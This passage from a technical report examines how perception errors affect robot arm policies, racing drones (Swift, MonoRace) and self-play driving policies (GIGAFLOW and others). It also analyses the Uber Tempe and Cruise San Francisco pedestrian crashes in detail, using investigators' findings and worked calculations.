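FOCI Policy estimated each pose once and then followed its path without checking the result. Looking again would help if the object had moved or the first estimate was poor, but a good object description does not make a policy look again. In Chapin and colleagues' cube-pushing task, the R3M policy could recover after a bad push, while the slot policy tended to get stuck.

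In *LiLo-VLA*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a retry into the system around the policy. For each step of a long task, the system estimates the target's pose, and a motion planner brings the gripper close to the target. The policy, a vision-language-action model that turns images and instructions into movements, then takes over, using a camera on the robot's wrist. The system covers other objects in the camera's images with black rectangles to keep them from distracting the policy. The researchers added similar rectangles to the training images to get the policy used to them.

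After each step, the system checks whether the target is where it should be. If a grasp has failed, it estimates the pose again, returns the gripper to its starting position above the object and retries. If a later step fails, such as placing the cup, the system treats the cup as dropped and goes back to picking it up.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 21 simulated tasks, then removed one part at a time.

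| Version | Cluttered tasks | Tasks of 9 to 16 steps | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82% | 44% | 69% |
| Without masking | 72% | 0% | 48% |
| Without recovery | 13% | 0% | 8% |

Recovery made the bigger difference of the two, but the simulator supplied true poses and masks, so the experiment shows only that retrying fixes clumsy movements. It didn't test whether retrying fixes perception errors. It also removed the whole recovery process at once, so it can't separate the benefit of a fresh pose from that of a second attempt.

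Retries matter in long tasks because one failed step ruins the whole sequence. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a robot completes eight steps in a row only 43% of the time. Allowing one retry per step raises this to 92% if the second attempt is independent of the first, but only to 65% if half the failures come from a perception error that repeats every time.

If a cup's handle is out of sight, another image from the same camera is likely to produce the same wrong pose. The robot needs to look from another side, which Yang and colleagues suggest as future work. They also report that transparent and largely hidden objects remain difficult.

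Their system also guards against smaller pose errors. During training, the researchers started the gripper from many slightly wrong positions, so the policy learned to correct its approach using the wrist camera. After this training, adding noise to the starting position caused no significant drop in success.

The system completed 85% of its runs on a real arm using estimated poses, across eight task set-ups with five trials each. A person judged whether each step had succeeded, because clutter and hidden objects made this hard to check automatically. The results therefore do not show whether the robot could have detected its own failures.

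### Errors that leave no trace

A failed grasp is easy to detect because the object is still on the table. Systems differ in how they respond to a failed grasp, and other errors may produce no signal.

| Event | POCR | FOCI Policy | LiLo-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grasp fails | The next image shows the cup on the table, but nothing makes the policy retry | The arm continues to the rack with an empty gripper | The check fails and the arm tries again |
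| The robot hangs up a lookalike | No signal | No signal | The check passes if it follows the same wrong cup |
| The arm knocks over a glass nearby | No check | No check | The check covers only the target |

These entries follow from how the systems work. The researchers did not stage the last two events.

A bystander can disappear from the description even when the segmenter works perfectly. In Shi and colleagues' laboratory, the step that discards background segments also removed people, along with wires and other clutter. This step raised success at picking up a simulated cup from 33.0% to 79.3%, but it leaves the policy with no information about a person reaching toward the pot. Masking in LiLo-VLA could have a similar effect, because the system would cover a person's hand with a black rectangle if the detector found it and treated it as a distraction.

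Motion planning offers some protection because a planner can avoid a shape without identifying it. LiLo-VLA's planner uses a point cloud, a set of measured surface points that includes things outside the list of task objects. FOCI Policy's planner steered around an obstacle between a grape and a scale, although the demonstration contained none. However, these planners control only the movement between objects. A learned policy or predicted path takes over for the final approach, when the gripper is closest to any objects beside its target. A planner could also miss a person's hand that arrives after the route is planned.

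An object description may capture a glass's shape correctly without indicating that the glass can break. Retrying can increase the danger, because the gripper passes the glass again. Success rates based only on where the target ends up would not reflect any damage to the glass. In a simulator, researchers could also record how far every other object moved and count a run as a failure if the glass fell over.

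## Learned controllers for a racing drone and a simulated car

Most of the robot arms learned by copying demonstrations. Swift, a racing drone, and GIGAFLOW, a driving policy, learned through reinforcement learning, and both act on a small set of numbers instead of an image. Swift's numbers come from a real camera and motion sensors, so they include sensor errors. Most of GIGAFLOW's come from a simulator that tracks the position of every object, which makes its safety record harder to interpret.

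### What Swift receives

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe a quadcopter that raced three human champions around a course of seven square gates. Its policy receives 31 numbers:

- 15 for the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation
- 12 for the positions of the next gate's four corners, relative to the drone
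- 4 for the previous command

The policy's output is a new command, which sets the total thrust and the speed of rotation around each axis.

The system has a map of the track, so it can work out where the next gate should be from the drone's estimated position. If the camera misses a gate, the gate stays in the policy's input, but its position there gradually becomes less accurate.

Swift estimates its position by visual-inertial odometry, which combines camera images with measurements of acceleration and rotation. The method adds up many small movements, so the errors add up too, and motion blur at high speed makes them worse. The gates let the system correct this drift:

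1. A neural network finds the corners of any visible gates in the camera image.
2. An algorithm uses the corners to calculate the drone's position relative to each gate.
3. The system matches each gate to the nearest one on the map, which gives the drone's position on the track.
4. A Kalman filter compares this position with the odometry and updates its estimate of the drift. The system then subtracts the drift from the odometry.

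In one dimension, and leaving out the speed of the drift, which the filter also tracks, the update is:

new drift = old drift + K × (measured drift − old drift), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the old estimate and R is the variance of the gate measurement, so larger values mean more uncertainty. Suppose the old estimate is 0.30 m and the measurement from a nearby gate is 0.50 m. If P is 0.04 and R is 0.01, K is 0.8 and the new estimate is 0.46 m. When the gate is farther away, a small error in the image causes a larger error in position. If that raises R to 0.16, K falls to 0.2 and the estimate moves only to 0.34 m. Swift sets R by shifting the detected corners slightly 20 times and measuring how much the calculated position changes.

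The drone could misidentify a gate at the third step. If the estimate has drifted far enough, the nearest gate on the map is the wrong one, and the correction would make the error worse. Gates close together would be easiest to confuse. Kaufmann and colleagues do not report any such case.

The reward also encouraged the policy to point the camera at the next gate, because seeing the gate makes the position estimate more accurate. The policy therefore learned to fly in a way that helps its perception, which an agent trained only on perfect states without such a reward cannot learn to do.

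### Training on errors from real flights

The researchers trained Swift's first policy in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. They then flew it on the real track, where a motion-capture system supplied the drone's exact position. During these flights, they also recorded state estimates from the drone's own sensors, which the policy did not use. From three runs, about 50 seconds of flight in total, they measured the difference between the estimated and true states at every moment.

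They fitted these differences with Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a range of plausible errors for each state of the drone. They used the models to generate new errors in the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. They also corrected the simulated physics with data from the same flights.

The generated errors persist over time, so an estimate that is half a metre out at one moment is still about half a metre out a moment later. The random noise in the Atari tests was independent from one moment to the next. A drone can average out that kind of noise, but a persistent error will make it hit the frame of a gate.

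Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift in simulation with three other controllers: a policy trained on true states and simple physics, a policy trained with randomised observations and physics, and a conventional controller that follows a precomputed path. All four completed the track with true states and simple physics. With the measured perception errors or more realistic physics, Swift still finished and was only slightly slower, but the other three could not complete a single lap.

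The failure of the policy trained on true states shows directly how much assuming perfect perception can hurt performance. The randomised policy also failed, which suggests that adding noise is not enough if the noise does not resemble the real errors.

This comparison favours Swift, because the test errors came from the model it had trained on. The researchers acknowledge that this is not entirely fair, so they also gave the measured errors to the other methods. All three then did better, but only Swift reliably completed the track. The real races are stronger evidence, because their errors did not come from a model.

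The method has a narrow range. The errors depend on the track, the drone and its sensors, and measuring them requires a motion-capture system. Swift's perception also relies on the track looking as it did in training, and the system can fail if, for example, the lighting changes. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest collecting data in more varied conditions.

### Racing an opponent that is not in the input

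Swift won most of its races against each pilot and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human.

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| **Total** | **25** | **15** |

Of the ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate and two from being slower.

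None of the 31 numbers describes the other drone. The omission is deliberate, and Kaufmann and colleagues state that Swift is "unaware of its opponent". Even if the gate detector works perfectly, the policy receives the same input whether the way to the gate is clear or blocked by another drone. As with the delivery cart's branch, memory would not help.

Collisions with the opponent decided four of the 25 races. Avoiding them would have given Swift at most 19 wins instead of 15. The gain might have been smaller, because a drone loses time when it makes room for another, and some of the collisions may have been unavoidable. Leaving out the opponent also affected tactics. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, whereas Swift always flies for the fastest expected time. Some of its gate collisions may have happened when it had enough of a lead to slow down, though the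 published results don't show this.

Leaving the opponent out of the policy's input was a reasonable choice for a first system, because the researchers could train one drone alone on an empty track and needed no detector for other drones. But solo laps could not reveal the resulting problem. Adding the opponent to the input would not be enough, because the policy would also have to train against other drones to learn how to respond to them.

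### A newer drone with the same omission

In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology won an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports a top speed of 28 metres per second, compared with about 22 for Swift. The rules allowed only one forward-facing camera and a set of motion sensors. The team's laboratory, MAVLab, calls this a major difference from earlier races (*Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*).

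The rules also banned outside tracking at every stage, so the team could not measure its perception errors as Swift's developers had. Instead, its software projected the mapped gates onto each camera image from the drone's estimated position and measured how well they overlapped with the gates that a neural network had found. A poor overlap meant that something in the estimate was wrong. The team used the overlap to recalibrate the camera's angle, which shifted after crashes and repairs. On one set of race data, 40 rounds of adjustment raised the overlap from 0.64 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect.

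MonoRace trained its control network on varied physics but, in a step back from earlier work, assumed a perfect state estimate. Its simulator also did not accurately model errors in vision. As a result, simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted real crashes less well. All the controllers finished about 90% of their simulated runs, but the one that won the main time trial finished five of its seven real flights.

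Both of the controller's crashes happened because thrust and vibration in sharp turns pushed the accelerometer to its 16 g limit, and the false readings quickly ruined the position estimate. To correct this, the team compared each reading with the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone's physics. If the two differ too much, the system uses the prediction and relies more on the camera. The controller finished two of four flights without this correction and all three with it. These are very few flights, but the researchers also ran a better test, using the corrected filter on data from a crashed flight. It accurately reconstructed the drone's path into the gate.

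Interference from a cable also corrupted between 8% and 75% of the camera images in each of ten recorded flights. MonoRace rejects gate corners that do not fit the expected pattern and positions too far from its prediction, so it could complete the course with half of its images corrupted. In the flight with 75% corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next. Even at top speed, 25 metres takes about 0.9 seconds, or 80 consecutive frames, and one valid frame midway might have prevented the crash.

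The system could catch these failures because it had a second source of information that disagreed with the first, but it had no second source for other drones. One event in Abu Dhabi put four drones on the track together, and *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes the event's purpose as testing collision avoidance and racing lines. MonoRace took off first, caught up with slower drones to lap them, flew into one, and finished third.

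Swift's successor therefore perceived gates better than Swift did, but it still could not perceive opponents. Bahnam and colleagues say that this did not hurt them in the races against humans, so how much it mattered depended almost entirely on the event. They expect the extra computation to be the main difficulty in adding opponent detection, since the drone has to do everything on board.

### A driver that learned from copies of itself

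*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) presents GIGAFLOW, a system developed at Apple. Other road users are central to its input. GIGAFLOW uses self-play, in which an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself. One policy controls all the moving vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in a simulated town, up to 150 at a time. The researchers vary the rewards, so some copies drive cautiously and others run red lights. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km in under ten days.

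| Input | Contents |
|---|---|
| Own vehicle | Speed, acceleration, steering angle, size, and position and angle in the lane |
| Lanes | The 80 nearest points, about 40 m apart, with distances to the next goal |
| Road edges | The 80 nearest points, about 1 m apart |
| Signals | Nearby stop lines and traffic lights |
| Other road users | Position, direction, velocity and size of the 20 nearest, within 200 m |

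The policy also receives its goals and reward settings, but not the type of any road user. Its input represents a pedestrian as a small box and a fixed obstacle as a stationary vehicle. A detector that mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist would change this input only if the measured size or motion also changed. Leaving out the type protects against wrong labels but removes a useful clue about what a road user might do next.

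The policy is also memoryless, so it keeps no record of a person who walks behind a van and drops out of the list.

### Which errors GIGAFLOW met

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that their simulator models uncertainty, but it covers only some of the errors that a real detector makes.

| Error | Included in training? |
|---|---|
| Noise in the vehicle's own state | Yes |
| Missing map points | Yes, a random 40% of road-edge points and 50% of lane points |
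| Missing distant road users | Yes, all but the nearest 20 |
| A nearby person hidden behind a vehicle | No |
| A detector missing a nearby road user | None described |
| A road user who isn't there | None described |
| Wrong position or size of another road user | None described |
| A wrong reading of a traffic light | None described, but the lights themselves were sometimes off or stuck on green |

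Up to 5% of the simulated drivers in training were sometimes blind to other vehicles. The researchers added them to represent inattentive drivers and excluded their experience from the training data, so the policy learned to avoid drivers who fail to notice other vehicles, but not how to drive when it might be failing to notice them itself.

The tests varied in realism. On CARLA, a driving simulator, the policy received the exact positions of all road users and a perfect map. On nuPlan and Waymax, which recreate recorded traffic, software had labelled the road users from real sensor data. The resulting data includes hidden objects, wrong or missing traffic-light states, and obstacles that appear at the last moment. The policy still beat the best previous results on both, without training on either.

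This is limited evidence that the policy tolerates some perception errors. Labelling software can usually use the whole recording, including later frames, so its output is probably more accurate than what a car's detector would produce while driving. The test drives were also short. The policy drove 1,118 scenarios on nuPlan and 44,097 on Waymax, each less than 100 metres long, for a total of at most about 4,500 km.

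Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision in these tests. They judged that nine of the 15 collisions on nuPlan were unavoidable because of sensor noise or an invalid starting position, such as another road user appearing inside the car's outline. Of the 187 on Waymax, they considered five avoidable and the policy's fault. Excluding impossible situations is fair when judging decisions, but an evaluation of the whole car would have to include collisions caused by perception.

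### Three million kilometres between incidents

GIGAFLOW's best-known result comes from a separate, much longer simulation in which vehicles averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. The human figures include crashes in which somebody failed to see something, while the simulated figure includes almost none because the policy's input came from the simulator.

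The researchers also made this simulation easier than training by reducing the random disturbances in the vehicles' movement, letting the policy act more often and setting all the drivers to put safety first. So the result shows that the policy makes very few fatal or otherwise serious mistakes when it is given every road user's position and shares the road with careful copies of itself. This is a considerable achievement in planning. It is also useful for building realistic traffic simulators, which is the purpose the paper presents.

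A simple calculation shows how little it reveals about a complete car. Suppose poor decisions cause one incident per 3 million km and perception errors cause one per 100,000 km. If the two are independent, their rates add up:

1 / (1/3,000,000 + 1/100,000) ≈ 97,000 km between incidents

Eliminating decision errors would raise the average distance between failures only to 100,000 km, while halving perception failures would raise it to about 188,000 km. The perception failure rate in this calculation is invented, and GIGAFLOW's tests provide no way to estimate the true rate.

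The two kinds of error may not be independent. A policy trained only with accurate positions gains nothing by leaving extra room for position errors, so it may learn to pass closer to other vehicles than a real car safely could.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that their work took place entirely in simulation and that a working system would need to model sensing and perception much more closely. Two other papers raise problems that better detectors would not fix. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that GIGAFLOW trained only on synthetic maps, and *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may not drive like people and may fail to coordinate with them.

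### An attempt to put self-play on real roads

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia want to use a policy of this kind in a real car. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained their policy on a detailed map of the city. They left the types of road users out of its input because their car's perception system cannot tell pedestrians from vehicles. This simple precaution matches the simulated input to what the real system can provide, which avoids one source of surprise.

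The two Tartu policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on three CARLA benchmarks, where GIGAFLOW scored between 92 and 99. All three policies received exact states, so imperfect perception does not explain the gap. The Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained on far less driving.

The researchers did, however, leave light poles out of the simulated car's input, and the car occasionally hit them. CARLA provides a bounding box for each pole, but the box extends over the road, so including it would have made an open lane look blocked. A more accurate outline of the pole would have avoided both problems.

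Hiding stop lines from the policy gave the opposite result, changing who gave way in only one of 63 scenarios where two vehicles approached a junction. The policy had no reward for giving way at a stop line and apparently never learned to use the lines, so this result is not evidence of robustness. A deletion test that shows no loss can mean that the object is unimportant or that the policy ignores something it should use. Distinguishing the two requires checking whether the original behaviour was right. In this case it was wrong, because the vehicle on the main road gave way to the one on the side road in 59% of cases.

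Sisask and colleagues call the assumption of perfect observation a more fundamental limitation than their low scores. They consider a perfect map of a single city realistic, but they don't consider perfect detection realistic, and they conclude that training must include hidden objects and detection errors.

### Replacing the object list with a camera

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, took a different route and trained a policy that drives from camera images. Self-play from images is too slow for a large network, so they divided the work into three stages:

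1. A teacher policy learns by self-play from true object states, much as GIGAFLOW did.
2. A student policy drives all the vehicles in a simulator that draws the world as plain boxes and strips. In each situation, the teacher supplies the path it would have taken, and the student learns to match it from the image.
3. The researchers adapt the student's image-processing network to real camera images by pairing them with simulated versions of the same scenes. The part that plans the path stays fixed.

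In tests on HUGSIM, a simulator with realistic images, the student completed 50.1% of its routes on average and had an overall driving score of 38.5. The same type of network trained on human driving had 49.8% and 35.7, so self-play worked about as well as human examples. Neither was close to driving safely, though. The student's route completion fell from 78.6% in easy scenes to 35.4% in the most extreme ones.

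The gap between 38.5 and GIGAFLOW's scores above 90 can't be attributed to real perception alone, because the scenes, networks and scoring rules all differ. A fair test would run one policy through the same scenes with true object states and then with a detector's output. This comparison still seems to be missing for self-play driving policies. The closest evidence comes from Swift's simulated trials, where the policy trained on true states went from completing the track to not finishing a lap, though a drone at racing speed has much less room for error than a car in town.

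Using a camera also does not guarantee that the student will react to objects missing from the teacher's input. Suppose a fallen branch lies in the lane and has no box in the simulator. The teacher's path would go straight through it, and the student would learn to copy that path. In the third stage, the real image with the branch would be paired with a simulated image of a clear road, so the network would learn to treat the two as the same and the policy would learn to ignore the branch, even though it is visible in the real image.

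## Two crashes in which a self-driving car misidentified a person

An object-based system can also fail on a kind of object it can represent. Two self-driving cars that hit pedestrians on public roads could both represent people, and each detected the pedestrian seconds before impact. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car kept changing its classification of a woman crossing the road and discarded the record of her movement each time. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi lost track of a woman whom another car had thrown into its lane. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her while trying to pull over.

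The investigators' accounts do not indicate that either car used reinforcement learning. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), mentions machine learning only as a general feature of developing such cars. Redactions hide much of the technical analysis of the Cruise robotaxi. In both crashes, the harm came through what appear to be written rules for acting on detected objects. As with the robot arms, a learned policy would face the same perception errors but might not respond to them in the same harmful way.

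### Tempe: the last 5.6 seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself along a Tempe avenue at about 45 mph, the speed limit. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

The car's software combined data from lidar, radar and cameras, and classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The NTSB reconstructed how the software classified the woman.

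| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
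| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking toward. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible. The car had slowed slightly before then, but only for a planned right turn.

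### Why each new class erased her path

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. When an object's class changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions.

This explains the pattern in the table. Each time the system newly classified the woman as a "vehicle" or "bicycle", it had no history for her and usually predicted that she would stay still. If the class lasted until the next reading, the system combined the new, very short history with the usual goal and predicted that she would travel along the lane, not across it.

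This was an identity switch, even though the sensors kept detecting her. In Tempe, the system lost her history when it changed her label, whereas in the simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, it lost a car's history when the car briefly disappeared from the object list.

The road's dimensions give a rough idea of what the lost history contained. The woman was about 3 metres from the median when the system first detected her and about 6 metres from it 1.7 seconds later, as she entered the left lane, so she was walking briskly, at about 1.7 metres per second. At that pace, she would be about 13 metres from the median at the moment of impact, within the car's lane, which ran from roughly 10 to 14 metres. Real measurements are noisier, but a straight line through her positions pointed to the collision almost four seconds before it happened, however the system classified her.

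A correct label might not have been enough either. The system assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. As a result, the car drove less cautiously around objects the system could not identify.

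### How much time the early detection offered

A car braking at a constant rate a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/2a. The car was travelling at 44.3 mph, or 19.8 metres per second, when it first detected the woman about 107 metres ahead. Tempe police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or 9.0 m/s², which gives:

19.8² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 22 metres

Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² (0.71 g) and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the limit took 1.4 seconds. The car would travel about 25 metres in that time and another 16 before stopping.

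| Braking | Distance to stop | Latest start before impact |
|---|---|---|
| As hard as the road allowed | 22 m | 1.1 s |
| At the software's limit immediately | 28 m | 1.5 s |
| At the software's limit, building up gradually | 41 m | 2.2 s |

These figures leave out any delay in the brakes. Even so, for more than three seconds after it first detected her, the system could still have predicted her path and stopped within its own limits.

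The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding. The real margin was probably about a second longer. The estimate appears to reserve a full 2.1 seconds for braking to a stop, but a braking car covers only half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in that time.

The car could probably have missed the woman without stopping. If it had begun braking gently, at 2 m/s², when it was 74 metres away and she was entering the left lane, it would have reached her path about 1.1 seconds later than it did. She would have walked almost 2 metres further by then, which would probably have taken her just clear of the car. If not, the car would have hit her at about 22 mph instead of 39. This is a strong argument for acting before the class is certain, because slowing gently for an object that turns out to be a vehicle in the next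 lane does little harm.

### One second without braking

The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, took no action for one second. Uber called this delay action suppression and had added it because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

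After the pause, a second rule let the car brake up to its permitted limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, without braking hard to make the collision less severe. The alarm therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, with no emergency braking.

The car was about 22 metres from the impact point when the pause began. Stopping in that distance required braking at about 0.85 g, which was possible on that road but exceeded the software's limit. Immediate full braking might just have prevented the crash, but with a brake delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would have hit her at about 14 mph.

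Removing the pause alone would have achieved much less, because the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph under the limit on how quickly braking could increase. The pause, the braking limits and the design choice not to brake just to make a collision milder therefore have to be judged together. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause could be reasonable in a system still under development, but found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

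Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also tested a standard XC90 with a moving dummy and a bicycle. That car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

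### The operator, the company and the state

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

Uber relied on one operator to watch the automated system for rare failures. The NTSB cites consistent research showing that people are poor at this task, and that they notice fewer failures when the system is more reliable. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's.

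Uber had good reason to expect someone to cross there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had reported people crossing away from crosswalks and were trained for it. But its software did not assign such pedestrians the goal of crossing. Uber's self-driving division also had no safety department and no manager whose sole responsibility was assessing the risks of road testing. The NTSB listed these weaknesses in safety management as contributing factors, along with the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

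### What Uber changed

Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 with revised software. The system now kept an object's past positions when its class changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second pause, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and let braking increase four times as quickly. If the deceleration limit of 7 m/s² stayed the same, the quicker increase would shorten the stopping distance in the earlier calculation from 41 to about 31 metres. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and each car again carried two people.

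Uber then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that the software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself and changed several things at once. Because the software classified her correctly, the test does not show how well it would have performed if its classification of her had kept changing.

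Uber also reported that false emergency braking did not increase after it removed the pause. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because by then the cars were driving no faster than 25 mph around a one-mile loop.

### San Francisco: a collision in the next lane

In January 2024, Cruise released two investigations it had commissioned into its crash (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. The law firm also interviewed no regulators.

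On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman entered a crosswalk against a red light and stopped in the path of a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, carried her forward and threw her into the next lane, where the robotaxi was driving. The Nissan's driver later fled.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman | 17.6 |
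| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake | 19.1 |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| After the stop | It drives about 6 m further, dragging her | Up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The robotaxi consistently classified the woman as a pedestrian and tracked her until shortly after the Nissan hit her. It also predicted her path and the Nissan's, and checked whether either would cross its own. The gap was in prediction rather than perception, because the robotaxi did not check whether the woman and the Nissan would collide.

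Investigators disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, a 2024 analysis, finds that the robotaxi had several possible ways to avoid its first impact with her.

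Exponent's own timings support the second view. The car had to start braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, and the Nissan had hit the woman 2.1 seconds before that. People need about two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, but a computer can react faster.

### How a frontal impact became a "side collision"

After the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi classified the woman only intermittently. Unlike in Tempe, this did not affect what the car did next, because its post-collision rules treated every object other than a vehicle like a pedestrian. The harmful error was in her position. The collision software was using a track that no longer matched where she was, so it could not correctly locate her when the car hit her or while she was underneath.

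Based on this inaccurate track, the software classified the crash as a side collision. The car therefore made an "outermost lane stop", in which it moves to the edge of the road before stopping. Exponent's analysis indicates that an accurate reading would have led to an emergency stop.

The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so even this rule should have kept it in place. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, and the software did not classify the position as a suitable place to stop, so the car drove forward with the woman beneath it.

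Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a wide-angle camera on the left side. The system briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The object description therefore did not distinguish a car with a person underneath from a car with clear space underneath, although the two situations required different actions.

The car finally stopped because the system treated evidence from the wheel sensors as a fault in the car. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and the left rear wheel began to turn differently from the others. The traction control system registered this 3.8 seconds after the impact. Two seconds later, the accumulated difference between the wheels triggered a fault response that ordered an immediate stop. A runtime monitor, which checks a system for signs of error while it operates, could use such evidence sooner.

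### When the safe response is the hazard

Self-driving cars need a fallback for when something goes wrong. Arizona's rules, as the NTSB quotes them, require driverless cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a reasonably safe state such as a complete stop. It often makes sense for the car to move out of traffic before stopping, since a car stopped in a busy lane can cause another crash.

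But pulling over is a driving manoeuvre that relies on the same description of the scene that may have just failed. In San Francisco, the car used an inaccurate track to choose the manoeuvre and an inaccurate map to determine that it still had to move. A correct track or a correct map would probably have prevented the dragging, as would a rule against moving after hitting something the car could no longer locate.

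According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and investigated before driving on, even without knowing exactly what the car had hit.

### What Cruise left out

Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning, and that more than 100 employees knew before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise planned to show a full video and answer questions, but nobody pointed out the dragging in its first meetings with the regulators. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly.

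Cruise was preoccupied with correcting early news reports that blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan. It showed journalists a video that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman, and it did not correct its public account after learning that she had been dragged. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators, but it relied mainly on documents and interviews from Cruise's side.

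California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. One stated reason, Cruise acknowledged, was that it had failed to disclose the dragging. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

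These failings came after the crash and did not cause the woman's injuries. They still mattered for safety, because the same software was driving other cars, and regulators did not know about the danger and so could not assess it.

### Waiting until the person is accounted for

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that a robotaxi should wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. It also says that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging.

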